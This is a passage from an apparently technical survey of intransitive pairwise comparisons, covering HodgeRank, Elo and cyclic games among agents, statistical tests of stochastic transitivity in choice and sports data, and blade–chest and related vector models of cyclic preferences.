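Jiang and colleagues tried the method on three data sets. The first covers six films from the Netflix data. Average ratings of these films drifted up or down over 74 months, so they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. For each pair, they took the share of customers who preferred one film minus the share who preferred the other. The table lists the resulting scores beside the mean ratings and scores from a website that collects film reviews.

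| Film | Review site | Mean rating | HodgeRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 85 | 3.87 | 0.138 |
| *Witness* | 77 | 3.86 | 0.107 |
| *October Sky* | 76 | 3.93 | 0.111 |
| *The Waterboy* | 66 | 3.38 | −0.252 |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 65 | 3.71 | −0.012 |
| *Dune* | 44 | 3.49 | −0.092 |

The cyclic share was 0.30. It was 0.77 when the researchers used differences in star ratings instead. They report 1.15 for ratios of star ratings, which must be an error, since a share cannot exceed 1.

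They prefer the first version because it has the smallest cyclic share. However, its ranking disagrees with the review site's on three of the 15 pairs, compared with two for star differences and four for mean ratings. A smaller cyclic share did not mean closer agreement with the critics, though six films are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The curl was more informative about individual pairs. Its ratio to the score difference exceeded 1 in only two cases (3.6 and 4.1), both concerning *Witness* and *October Sky*. These films' scores differ by only 0.004, so even a small cycle puts their order in doubt.

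The second data set, the exchange rates among seven currencies on 6 November 2007, has almost no cyclic part. The logarithms of the rates cancel around every triangle, so the scores give each currency a single value. The euro's value is 2.489 and the dollar's is 1.710, and dividing the first by the second gives the quoted rate of 1.456 dollars per euro. All the rates came from one online converter, which may have calculated some of them from others.

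The third example uses links among the websites of 107 British universities. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, scores a site by how often a random surfer would visit it in the long run. For each pair of sites, Jiang and colleagues divided the surfer's chance of getting from one to the other in $k$ steps by the chance of the reverse trip, and used the logarithm of that ratio as the flow. HodgeRank's order differed from PageRank's on 7.1% of pairs for $k = 1$, 0.3% for $k = 2$ and 0.05% for $k = 4$.

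This convergence is guaranteed because, after many steps, the starting point no longer affects the ratio, which depends only on the two PageRank scores. HodgeRank was also no better than PageRank as a guide to research quality. PageRank disagreed with the official 2001 research assessment on 9.7% of pairs, while HodgeRank disagreed on 13.6% with one step and 9.7% with four.

### Games between agents

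*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) applies the split to programs that play one another. Such programs often receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. These ratings are Bradley–Terry scores in different units, so they can reproduce all the win probabilities only if every curl is zero.

Three Go programs in the data form a majority cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted win rates of 41%, 67% and 42% for these winners, so its favourite was wrong in two of the three contests. With a small vector model of the cyclic part added, the predicted favourite was right in all three.

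The same paper shows that the scores depend on who else is in the pool. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, all three scores are zero. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B has two opponents it nearly always beats and A has two it nearly always loses to. B's score rises to 1.15 and A's falls to −1.15, although neither program has changed. The ranking part now accounts for a tenth of the squared log-odds, up from zero.

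Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extend the split to infinitely many agents, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights. If $\phi(v,w)$ is agent $v$'s advantage over agent $w$, then

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w),$$

where $f(v)$ is $v$'s average advantage over the whole population and $c(v,w)$ averages to zero over $w$ for every $v$.

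The split helps explain when self-play works. In self-play, an agent trains against its current version until it can beat it, then repeats the process with the new version. If there is no cyclic part, beating the current version means having a higher $f$, so each new version does better against every opponent. In rock–paper–scissors, the agent would move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without getting any better overall.

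Self-play can work even when the cyclic part is non-zero. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues also define monotonic games, in which the advantage is an increasing function of $f(v) - f(w)$. On the margin scale, a game that follows Elo's formula is monotonic and usually has a cyclic part, but an agent that beats the current version also beats every weaker one. In such games, self-play works better than training against a fixed weak opponent, because an agent that already beats that opponent in nearly every game has little left to learn from it.

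For games with real cycles, their algorithm trains a population of agents. It finds a mixture of agents that no single member of the population beats on average, then trains each agent in the mixture against the members it already beats or ties. They tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a related continuous game. In both, the resulting population outperformed self-play's final agent. Self-play did worse partly because the researchers kept only its final agent. When they also kept all the earlier versions, self-play slightly outperformed two simpler population methods in Blotto but still came last in the continuous game.

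## Testing for intransitivity in people, sports and games

Chance alone can produce cycles. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. These probabilities contain no majority cycle, but if each pair meets 21 times, the observed majorities will form a cycle about one time in six. If all the items are equally good and there are no ties, a quarter of all triples form cycles on average, and more meetings per pair do not reduce that share.

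A statistical test compares the results with what chance would produce if a particular condition held, so its conclusion depends on which condition is tested. If the observed frequencies match the running example exactly (0.80, 0.55 and 0.60 around the cycle), rejecting each condition at the 5% level requires the following amounts of data.

| Condition | Comparisons per pair needed to reject it |
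|---|---|
| Additive log-odds (Bradley–Terry) | about 15 |
| WST | about 270 |
| Mixture of rankings | no number is enough |

Rejecting additivity takes little data because the log-odds sum to 1.99 around the cycle instead of zero. Rejecting WST takes more, because every win rate in the cycle must be shown to exceed 50%, and B's 55% against C is hard to tell from 50%. No amount of data would reject a mixture of rankings, because the example satisfies the triangle condition.

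### Counting cycles

In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith proposed counting the triples whose majorities form cycles, and researchers still use their count. But the count can be a poor measure of how far a table is from an order. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, 102 items start in perfect order. Reversing the result between two items that are two places apart creates one cyclic triple, while reversing the result between the first and last items creates 100.

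*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) counted majority cycles, which violate WST, in seven benchmark data sets, without correcting for chance. The number of records per possible pair shows how much data lies behind each figure.

| Data | Items | Comparisons per pair | Reported cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 10 | 2,222 | 0% |
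| Election | 16 | 369 | 0.44% |
| Jokes | 100 | 180 | 1.77% |
| Characters in a fighting game | 35 | 8 | 23.86% |
| Sushi, large set | 100 | 5 | 26.87% |
| Films | 1,682 | 0.1 | 0.19% |
| Players of the online game Dota | 757 | 0.04 | 97.58% |

The three data sets with at least 180 comparisons per pair have few or no cycles. The data sets in which about 25% of triples are cyclic have five to eight comparisons per pair, and coin flips would produce about the same share.

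Three of the figures are also too high to be what Duan and colleagues describe, which is a percentage of all possible directed loops, two for each triple. Without ties, a triple can form only one of its two loops, and even the most cyclic table possible would score below 14% in any of these three data sets. Ties, missing pairs or a different denominator must have inflated the numbers. On the data sets where Duan and colleagues could test prediction, their vector model, which allows for cycles, was at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate than Bradley–Terry.

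### Choices between gambles

Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles in which the chance of winning, shown as an area on a wheel, rose in steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell. He expected some people to behave like the employer in his example, taking the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose chances look much the same, but the better chance when they compared the two extremes. He selected eight of the 18 volunteers because their choices in a preliminary session suggested that they were prone to cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated choices in between.

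Tversky tested WST with a likelihood-ratio test and reported that some participants violated it. The test divides the probability of the data under the best-fitting table of any kind by their probability under the best-fitting table that satisfies WST, and its statistic is twice the logarithm of this ratio. Statisticians normally compare the statistic with a chi-square distribution, but that is wrong when the condition being tested consists of inequalities. Suppose the condition is $P_{AB} \ge 1/2$ and the true probability is exactly 1/2. About half the time the data satisfy the condition and the statistic is zero, which a chi-square variable almost never is. The correct reference is a chi-bar-square distribution, a mixture of chi-squares with different degrees of freedom that can include a spike at zero.

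Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one of the WST violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of this correction.

They object to WST itself, because someone whose ranking varies from day to day can violate it without ever having a cyclic preference. They tested the triangle condition instead, which for five gambles amounts to 20 inequalities. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly ($p = 0.01$). The number of violations was a poor guide to significance. One participant violated six inequalities by small amounts ($p = 0.34$), and another violated just one ($p = 0.20$).

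Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. They used three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, with prizes updated to between $22.40 and $28; a set with equal expected winnings; and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. In 18 of the 54 data sets, the choice frequencies violated the triangle condition. Only two of these violations were significant, both from the same student, and a 5% test would produce two or three by chance.

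Counting cycles would have singled out different students. One student's choices, split into 20 rounds, contained 49 cyclic triples out of 200, nearly as many as coin flips would give. Yet this student's overall frequencies fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly. The student whose choices violated the condition had 29 cyclic triples in one of the two sets.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, and found four significant violations. But four of 12 gray jays showed significant violations. In neuroscience, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* later applied the mixture test to five items with 15 choices per pair.

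Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak but argued that the triangle condition could not settle whether preferences were transitive. Suppose a person compares each pair of A, B and C once in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks the person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 the person makes the opposite choices. Every block is cyclic, but the choices in the first cycle each have a frequency of 0.66, and their sum of 1.98 is within the triangle condition's limit of 2.

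Regenwetter and colleagues had estimated the power of their test at 76.6%, averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen tables that no mixture of rankings could produce. That estimate does not apply to Birnbaum's example, because a mixture of rankings could also produce its table. The cycles can be seen only in the pattern of choices within each block, and Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that shows those patterns.

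Birnbaum's other objection was that the test treats every choice as an independent draw from an unchanging mixture. Of the 18 students, 15 gave answers that were more alike in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted. He preferred a model in which a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block and each answer has some chance of being an error. Asking every question twice per block lets researchers estimate the error rate $e$, because the two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. If 18% of these pairs of answers differ, the error rate is 10%.

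In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that further independence tests Birnbaum published in 2012 had unknown false-alarm rates and that the results did not replicate within the same participant.

The dispute over method has had little effect on the conclusion that few people have intransitive preferences among Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum and a colleague had applied the error model to one triple of similar gambles and estimated that about 1% of 327 participants were truly intransitive. *Risky decision making* lists three attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern, all of which found few people who fit it. Birnbaum nevertheless suspected that a small minority do have cyclic preferences. One of the 18 students followed the same four-gamble cycle in 12 of 20 rounds. If the choices were independent and came from transitive rankings, the probability of that many would be 0.008, although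 such a cycle could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles.

Two other results point towards real cycles. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare how well competing models account for Tversky's data, and favoured his conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings. More recently, Butler and Pogrebna used gambles that beat one another in a circle, much as Efron's dice do. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that they found violations of WST and attributed them to intransitive preferences rather than noise.

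Additive formulas have fared worse than transitivity in studies of choice. Ballinger and Wilcox found that SST usually held but every additive curve failed, which is consistent with most people having an order of preference but choice probabilities that do not follow a simple curve.

### Evidence that transitivity holds

Failing to reject WST is only weak support for it, because a test on a small sample may fail to reject WST even when it is badly violated. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead makes the failure of WST the null hypothesis, so rejecting the null is evidence that WST holds.

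The statistic measures how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest table that violates WST. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their comparisons, B beats C in 70% and A beats C in 75%. There are two ways to break WST: lower A's frequency against C to one half, or lower the other two frequencies to one half. With $n$ comparisons per pair, the cost of moving a frequency $x$ to one half is

$$2n\bigl[x\log(2x) + (1-x)\log(2-2x)\bigr].$$

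For $n = 100$, the first change gives a value of 26.2 and the second 20.5. The statistic is the lowest such value over all triples, here 20.5. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 4.23, so the test supports WST. With only 20 comparisons per pair, the same frequencies would give 4.1, just below the critical value. In the running example, the statistic is zero because the frequencies already form a cycle.

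The critical value stays at 4.23 for any number of items. Every triple must reach it, including any that truly violates WST, and Toyoda proves that the worst-case probability of this happening by chance is the same as with three items. However, three closely matched items can keep the whole test from reaching significance. If A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time, the statistic reaches 4.23 only after about 1,300 comparisons per pair.

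Toyoda compared the test with a 2021 procedure by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, whose guarantee holds only if every probability is at least a chosen distance from one half. In simulations with two even contests, the older procedure's false-alarm rate rose far above 5% as the data grew, while the new test's rate stayed near 5%. The older procedure generally had more power when every favourite won 55% of the time. When favourites won 65% of the time, the new test reached high power with fewer comparisons. The new test requires every pair to meet equally often, so it can't be used with most sports schedules, and there is no equivalent yet for SST.

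### Additivity in basketball

A different test, by Singh and Davidov, checks whether measured results such as points margins are additive. It sums HodgeRank's squared residuals, weighting each pair by its number of meetings, and compares the total with totals simulated from an additive model with the same schedule.

In one simulation, each pair among 30 items met 10 times, and the only departure from additivity was a pair of overlapping cycles among four items. The residual test detected it 82% of the time and the Kendall–Smith count 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The count ignores the size of each result, and a version that used the sizes detected the departure 50% of the time. The count also includes cycles that arise by chance. Thirty items form 4,060 triples, and if most pairs are nearly even, about 1,000 of these will be cyclic by chance, so a few real cycles hardly change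 the total.

The residual test can be used without knowing where the cycles are. With three weaker cycles, a standard regression test of the right triples had a power of 71%, compared with 37% for the residual test. With stronger cycles, the regression test's power was only 35% when it tested the wrong triples, while the residual test detected the departure nearly every time. Very uneven schedules weaken the residual test, because pairs with few meetings add mostly noise. In one such case, dropping pairs with fewer than 10 meetings raised its power from 11% to 68%.

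Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine NBA seasons from 2015–16 to 2024–25, leaving out 2019–20 because of the pandemic. It rejected additivity in all nine, with p-values below 0.001 except in 2023–24, when the p-value was 0.045.

These rejections do not show that any teams form a majority cycle. Additivity would fail without a cycle if A beat B by 8 points on average and B beat C by 8, but A beat C by only 12 because it rested its best players once it was far ahead. Singh and Davidov note that a cyclic part makes intransitivity likely but not certain.

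Their model also has no term for home advantage, and it assumes that a team's expected result against each opponent stays the same all season. Some pairs of teams meet three times, so one of them gets an extra home game. Injuries and trades could matter more. If a team loses its best player in January, opponents it met earlier will look weaker than opponents it meets later, and no single set of scores will fit both groups. Either effect could add to the residual even if there is no cycle in the teams' underlying strengths.

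Singh and Davidov looked for the teams responsible by finding cycles in head-to-head records and removing them until none remained. This method identified 12 teams in 2023–24, the season with the weakest evidence against additivity. It doesn't account for chance and treats a split series as a win for either side, so it can find cycles where there are none.

The list of teams also changed a good deal from year to year. A team on the list had a 51% chance of being on it the next season, compared with 39% for a team not on it. Singh and Davidov used one season's list to look for violations in resampled data from the next, and the test rejected additivity in 2% to 70% of samples, depending on the season. Lasting stylistic mismatches between particular teams should have given more consistent results.

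### Chess, StarCraft and programs

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) argues that Elo's additive formula can fail even when players have a clear order. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.90. These probabilities satisfy WST and MST but not SST. If all pairs meet equally often, player 2 has the highest expected win total (1.35, against 1.10 for player 1), so Elo ranks player 2 first and wrongly predicts that player 2 will beat player 1.

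Their alternative gives each player two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and sets the log-odds to

$$M_{ij} = u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

If every $v_i$ is positive, this equals $v_i v_j\,(u_i/v_i - u_j/v_j)$. The ratio $u_i/v_i$ acts as the player's strength, and the stronger player is always the favourite. Bertrand and colleagues call $v_i$ consistency, because a player with a higher value is more likely to beat weaker opponents and to lose to stronger ones. If we plot each player at $(u_i, v_i)$, the players have a full order when the origin lies outside the region the points enclose, and a single majority cycle runs through all of them when it lies inside.

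Any log-odds table is a sum of components of this form, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of them can be transitive, meaning that it satisfies WST without ties. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive. The smaller components may add cycles, so a game that is transitive under this definition can still contain some. Even a transitive component can violate MST. For example, suppose three players have strengths 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies 1, 10 and 1. The log-odds are then 10 for the first player against the second, 10 for the second against the third, and only 2 for the first against the third.

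Bertrand and colleagues fitted the largest component to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and to 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, every $v_i$ was positive, so the fitted component was fully transitive. StarCraft was less transitive, even when they kept only pairs with more than 200 games.

This describes a fitted model rather than testing significance, so it neither rejects nor confirms WST for the full tables. Keeping only frequent opponents reduces noise but leaves most pairs blank, which hides any cycle that includes a blank pair. The evidence against additivity is stronger. When Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the results in a collection of games between programs, their model generally predicted the hidden results better than Elo. The gains were largest in games known to be cyclic,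 such as Colonel Blotto.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), by contrast, emphasises evidence against transitivity. It cites violations among Go programs and in records of human chess games, and earlier work by Czarnecki and others which found that large parts of the strategy space in real games are extremely non-transitive. Both sets of findings can be right, because the strategy space includes every possible way of playing, many of them weak, while the chess data in Bertrand and colleagues' study come from strong players who chose to play each other dozens of times.

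## Blade–chest and other vector models of cyclic preferences

HodgeRank measures the cyclic part of a table, but it does not describe that part with fewer numbers or predict it for pairs that have never met. Vector models can do both, by giving each item a short list of numbers and calculating each pair's log-odds from the two items' lists.

### Three items in a plane

The smallest model of this kind gives item $i$ a vector $x_i = (u_i, v_i)$ and sets the log-odds to the cross product

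$$M_{ij} = x_i \times x_j = u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

This is the formula that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess and StarCraft. To embed the running example, let A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.386) and C = (−0.145, −0.405). Then

$$\begin{aligned} A \times B &= 1(1.386) - 0(0) = 1.386,\\ B \times C &= 0(-0.405) - 1.386(-0.145) = 0.201,\\ C \times A &= -0.145(0) - (-0.405)(1) = 0.405. \end{aligned}$$

These are the log-odds for 0.80, 0.55 and 0.60.

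The cross product equals the product of the two lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from the first vector to the second. An item therefore beats every item less than 180° counterclockwise from it. Here, measured counterclockwise, B is 90° from A, C is 160° from B, and A is 110° from C, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

If all the vectors fit within less than half a circle, there is no cycle, because the item furthest clockwise beats all the others, the next one beats the rest, and so on. For vectors of length 1, a spread of up to 90° guarantees SST, up to 120° guarantees MST, and anything below 180° guarantees WST. For example, with vectors at 0°, 80° and 160°, the first item beats the second 73% of the time, as the second does the third, but the first beats the third only 58% of the time.

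Two-dimensional vectors can also represent Efron's four dice exactly, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.693), C = (−1, −0.223) and D = (0, −0.693). These vectors reproduce each die's 2/3 probability of beating the next in the cycle, C's 5/9 probability of beating A, and the even odds between B and D.

Balduzzi and colleagues define the disc game, in which every point of a disc is an agent and the cross product of two agents' positions gives the advantage of one over the other. The agent at the centre ties with every other agent, and each of the others loses to half the disc, so no agent beats all the rest.

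### Blades and chests

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade–chest model in 2016. Each player has two vectors of length $d$, a blade $b_i$ for attack and a chest $c_i$ for defence. In the distance form, a player does well when its blade is close to the opponent's chest:

$$M_{ij} = \lVert b_j - c_i\rVert^2 - \lVert b_i - c_j\rVert^2.$$

The inner-product form is

$$M_{ij} = b_i\cdot c_j - b_j\cdot c_i.$$

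Either form can include a strength term, $s_i - s_j$. The inner-product form is the cross product above when $d = 1$, and a sum of $d$ cross products when $d$ is larger.

The two forms are closely related. Expanding the squares in the distance form gives

$$2(b_i\cdot c_j - b_j\cdot c_i) + \bigl(\lVert c_i\rVert^2 - \lVert b_i\rVert^2\bigr) - \bigl(\lVert c_j\rVert^2 - \lVert b_j\rVert^2\bigr),$$

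which is twice the inner-product form plus a difference in strengths. Once both forms have free strength terms, they can represent exactly the same tables. Gu, Duan and Kashima, in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*, report that the inner-product form always predicts better in practice, which must then be due to how the two forms are fitted.

Training maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty,

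$$\sum_{i \ne j} n_{ij}\log P_{ij} - \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the software that Chen released with the model, the penalty can apply to the lengths of the vectors, to the distances between blades and chests, or to both. Setting $d = 0$ and keeping the strengths gives Bradley–Terry.

Chen and Joachims also proved that, with enough dimensions, the model can represent any log-odds table. In the inner-product form, let $b_i$ have a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $c_j$ be half of column $j$ of the table. Then $b_i \cdot c_j - b_j \cdot c_i = M_{ij}/2 - M_{ji}/2 = M_{ij}$. This construction uses $n$ dimensions, so the vectors contain more numbers than the table does.

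### Every table is a sum of planes

Half as many dimensions are enough, because of a classical theorem about skew-symmetric matrices. Their non-zero eigenvalues are imaginary and come in pairs, $\pm i\omega$. Each pair corresponds to a plane, in which the matrix rotates vectors by a quarter turn and stretches them by $\omega$. The rank is therefore even, and a table of rank $2k$ has the form

$$M = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \omega_l\,(p_l q_l^{\mathsf T} - q_l p_l^{\mathsf T}),$$

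where the $p_l$ and $q_l$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 with one entry per item. Item $i$'s coordinates in plane $l$ are entry $i$ of $p_l$ and of $q_l$, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\omega_l}$. *From Scalar Games to Unconstrained Network Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists several uses of this decomposition in game theory, and *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes it as writing any symmetric zero-sum game as a sum of disc games.

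The squares of the $\omega_l$ add up to the total squared log-odds, so each plane accounts for a share of that total. The running example has a single plane with $\omega = 1.46$, whose square is the total of 2.13 from the HodgeRank section. For larger tables, keeping only the $k$ planes with the largest $\omega_l$ gives the closest table of rank $2k$.

Bradley–Terry is the rank-2 case in which one coordinate is constant. If $x_i = (s_i, 1)$, the cross product is $s_i - s_j$. The vectors all end on a horizontal line above the origin, so their directions span less than half a circle. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any other non-zero constant only rescales the scores.

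Scores therefore take up a separate plane, and a table that combines scores with one plane of cycles generally has rank 4. Bertrand and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic data. They averaged the log-odds of two games, one that follows Elo and one whose players form a single large cycle. On hidden pairs, the mean squared error was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for one plane and 0.0025 for two planes.

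A single plane also cannot contain both a majority cycle and an item that beats every member of the cycle. The vectors in the cycle surround the origin, while everything an item beats lies on one side of a line through the origin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove this for a model whose vectors represent chatbot responses. Two planes can be enough, but for any fixed number of planes, some cycles still rule out an item that beats every member. Adding a separate score for each item solves the problem, since an item with a high enough score beats the whole cycle.

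A cycle of any length can fit in one plane, because any number of vectors spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the longest cycle as a lower limit on the dimension, but in their example each agent beats the next one, loses to the one before it, and ties with all the others. With 101 agents, these ties give the table rank 100, so it needs 50 planes.

### How the other models fit in

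| Model | Log-odds of $i$ over $j$ | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $s_i - s_j$ | 2 |
| Disc game | $x_i \times x_j$ | 2 |
| Blade–chest with strengths | $b_i\cdot c_j - b_j\cdot c_i + s_i - s_j$ | $2d + 2$ |
| Multidimensional Elo | $s_i - s_j$ plus $k$ cross products | $2k + 2$ |
| Duan and colleagues | $x_i^{\mathsf T}\Sigma x_j + x_i^{\mathsf T}\Gamma x_i - x_j^{\mathsf T}\Gamma x_j$ | $d + 2$ |
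| Gu and colleagues | $s_i - s_j + Y_{ij} - Y_{ji}$, with $Y$ of rank $D$ | $2D + 2$ |

Balduzzi and colleagues used multidimensional Elo in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to correct Elo's predictions for three Go programs. Across all eight programs in their data, adding one plane cut the typical error in the win probabilities from about 11 percentage points to 5. These errors compare each model with the full table of win rates, so they measure fit rather than prediction.

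Bertrand and colleagues found that their planes without separate scores predicted held-out results better than multidimensional Elo, with fewer parameters. But their version of multidimensional Elo may have been at a disadvantage. They report that it had an error of 0.0027 on synthetic data that followed Elo exactly, which it should have fitted almost perfectly because it includes Elo as a special case.

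Duan and colleagues learn a matrix $\Sigma$ that determines how two vectors interact and a matrix $\Gamma$ that turns each vector into a strength. Their model is more expressive than blade–chest, as they argue, only if blade–chest has no strength terms. Since $\Sigma$ is skew-symmetric, a change of coordinates turns the interaction term into a sum of at most $d/2$ cross products. The other two terms are strengths that depend on the vectors. Blade–chest with free strengths can represent all three terms.

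Gu and colleagues replace the blades and chests with a single matrix $Y$ and limit its rank. Rank 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model, and rank 1 is enough to allow cycles. In practice, they calculate $Y_{ij}$ with a neural network that takes both players as input. The network has to be nonlinear, because if it were linear, $Y_{ij} - Y_{ji}$ would just be a difference between the two players' scores.

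Two other models don't limit the rank. In 2005, David Causeur and François Husson gave each item a point in the plane and used the distance between two items' points as the size of the pair's log-odds. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) mentions a later extension to more dimensions. According to Makhijani and Ugander, the model takes the sign from the data, so the favourite is whichever item won more of the pair's meetings. The model allows cycles, but the distances must obey the triangle inequality. The running example breaks it, because 1.39 is more than 0.20 and 0.41 combined.

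In Makhijani and Ugander's own model, each item has three attribute values. Every contest adds fresh noise to each value, and the item that leads on at least two attributes wins. The model can reproduce the running example if C has a huge lead on the first attribute, A on the second and B on the third. In every pair, each item then almost certainly wins one attribute, and the remaining attribute decides the contest. We can set the gap between A and B on the first attribute so that A leads 80% of the time, and set the other two deciding gaps in the same way.

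The same construction can approximate any three-item table arbitrarily closely. Independent dice cannot, because at least one probability in a three-item cycle must be 0.618 or lower, and at least one in a longer cycle must be below 3/4. The voting model has no such limit for cycles of any length. However, three attributes are not enough to represent every table with five or more items.

### Different vectors, same probabilities

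For any fitted set of vectors, other sets give the same probabilities. In the running example, doubling every first coordinate and halving every second one gives A = (2, 0), B = (0, 0.693) and C = (−0.290, −0.203) without changing the cross products. A's vector, which was shorter than B's, is now almost three times as long. Any linear transformation with determinant 1 likewise leaves one plane's predictions unchanged. We therefore can't learn anything about an item from its vector's length or direction alone.

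The data alone also cannot show that a player's blade vector measures attack. In the inner-product form, swapping every player's blade and chest vectors and reversing the sign of the old blade vector leaves the log-odds unchanged.

Strength terms add another ambiguity, because shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes their cross products only by a difference of scores. If $m$ is the average vector, then

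$$x_i \times x_j = (x_i - m)\times(x_j - m) + (x_i \times m) - (x_j \times m).$$

In the running example, $m = (0.285, 0.327)$, and centring the vectors gives exactly HodgeRank's split. The cross products of the centred vectors are the cyclic part, and $x_i \times m$ is item $i$'s score. Multidimensional Elo imposes centring as a constraint, so its scores can be read as averages. Without such a constraint, a blade–chest model's strengths cannot be read as a ranking, because another equally good fit can order the items differently.

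After allowing for these transformations, a model with $k$ planes has $k(2n - 2k - 1)$ free parameters. For 100 items, that is 197 parameters for one plane and 945 for five, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry and 4,950 for the full table.

### Fitting the vectors and predicting results

Bradley–Terry's log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that a model capable of cycles cannot have a log-likelihood that is concave in its item parameters. Suppose that $\log P$ were concave and that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability above 1/2. The average of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) is $(m, m)$, where $m$ is the mean of the three items' parameters. Concavity would put the probability at $(m, m)$ above 1/2, but an item must beat its own copy with probability exactly 1/2.

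Fitting can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best. When Makhijani and Ugander repeated each fit five times, the results were almost equally good, though none of their data sets had more than 100 items. Bertrand and colleagues optimize the two coordinates in turn, since the problem is concave in each when the other is fixed. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* limits the sum of the table's singular values instead of using vectors. This keeps the problem concave and allows error guarantees.

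Gu and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry, blade–chest and their own model on half of each data set and tested them on 30%. Accuracy is the percentage of test comparisons that the predicted favourite won.

| Data | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Blade–chest gain (points) | Gu and colleagues' gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, small set | 65.25% | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Sushi, large set | 62.57% | −0.22 | 3.06 |
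| Films | 67.85% | 0.07 | 1.88 |
| Election A5 | 64.78% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Election A9 | 60.28% | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Election A17 | 51.89% | 1.16 | 4.09 |
| Election A48 | 59.93% | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Election A81 | 60.13% | 0.05 | 1.81 |
| Fighting game | 50.79% | 1.02 | 4.17 |
| Dota | 63.34% | 0.98 | 1.51 |
| Pokémon | 81.57% | 3.38 | 7.92 |

The blade–chest gain is negligible or negative in six of the 11 data sets. The gain is clearest for Pokémon, a game whose creature types are designed to counter one another. For the fighting game, the gain is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, and Duan and colleagues found no gain. In their five tests, blade–chest beat Bradley–Terry by at most 0.09 points.

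The larger gains in the last column may not come from modelling cycles. A neural version of blade–chest did about as well, and Gu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the neural network. Results on the small sushi set, which contains no majority cycle, cast doubt on that explanation too. Duan and colleagues found that picking the majority winner of each pair was right 65.5% of the time on this set. With more than 2,000 comparisons per pair, no method that predicts a single winner for each pair can do much better, yet Gu and colleagues report 66.3%. A difference in test data or procedure may account for part of their gain.

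Accuracy can also hide errors. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a transitive model picks the wrong favourite in two of eight pairs but loses only 2.1 points of accuracy, because those two pairs rarely met.

### Pairs that have never met

If each pair has its own probability and transitivity is not assumed, the data give no information about a pair that has never been compared. Vector models can predict such a pair, but they need more results than Bradley–Terry. When the other items' scores are known, Bradley–Terry can place a new item from its record against one opponent. A vector model with one plane needs records against two opponents whose vectors are not parallel, and a model with $k$ planes needs at least $2k$ opponents. If the opponents' vectors are nearly parallel, small errors in the records cause large errors in the new item's position.

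The prediction also depends heavily on the number of planes. Suppose we add a fourth item, D, to the running example, and it beats A and B 70% of the time each but has never been compared with C. Bradley–Terry predicts that D beats C 68% of the time. A one-plane model predicts only 41%, because no item in the plane can beat all three members of the cycle. With a second plane, or a separate score for D, any probability of D beating C would fit the existing results.

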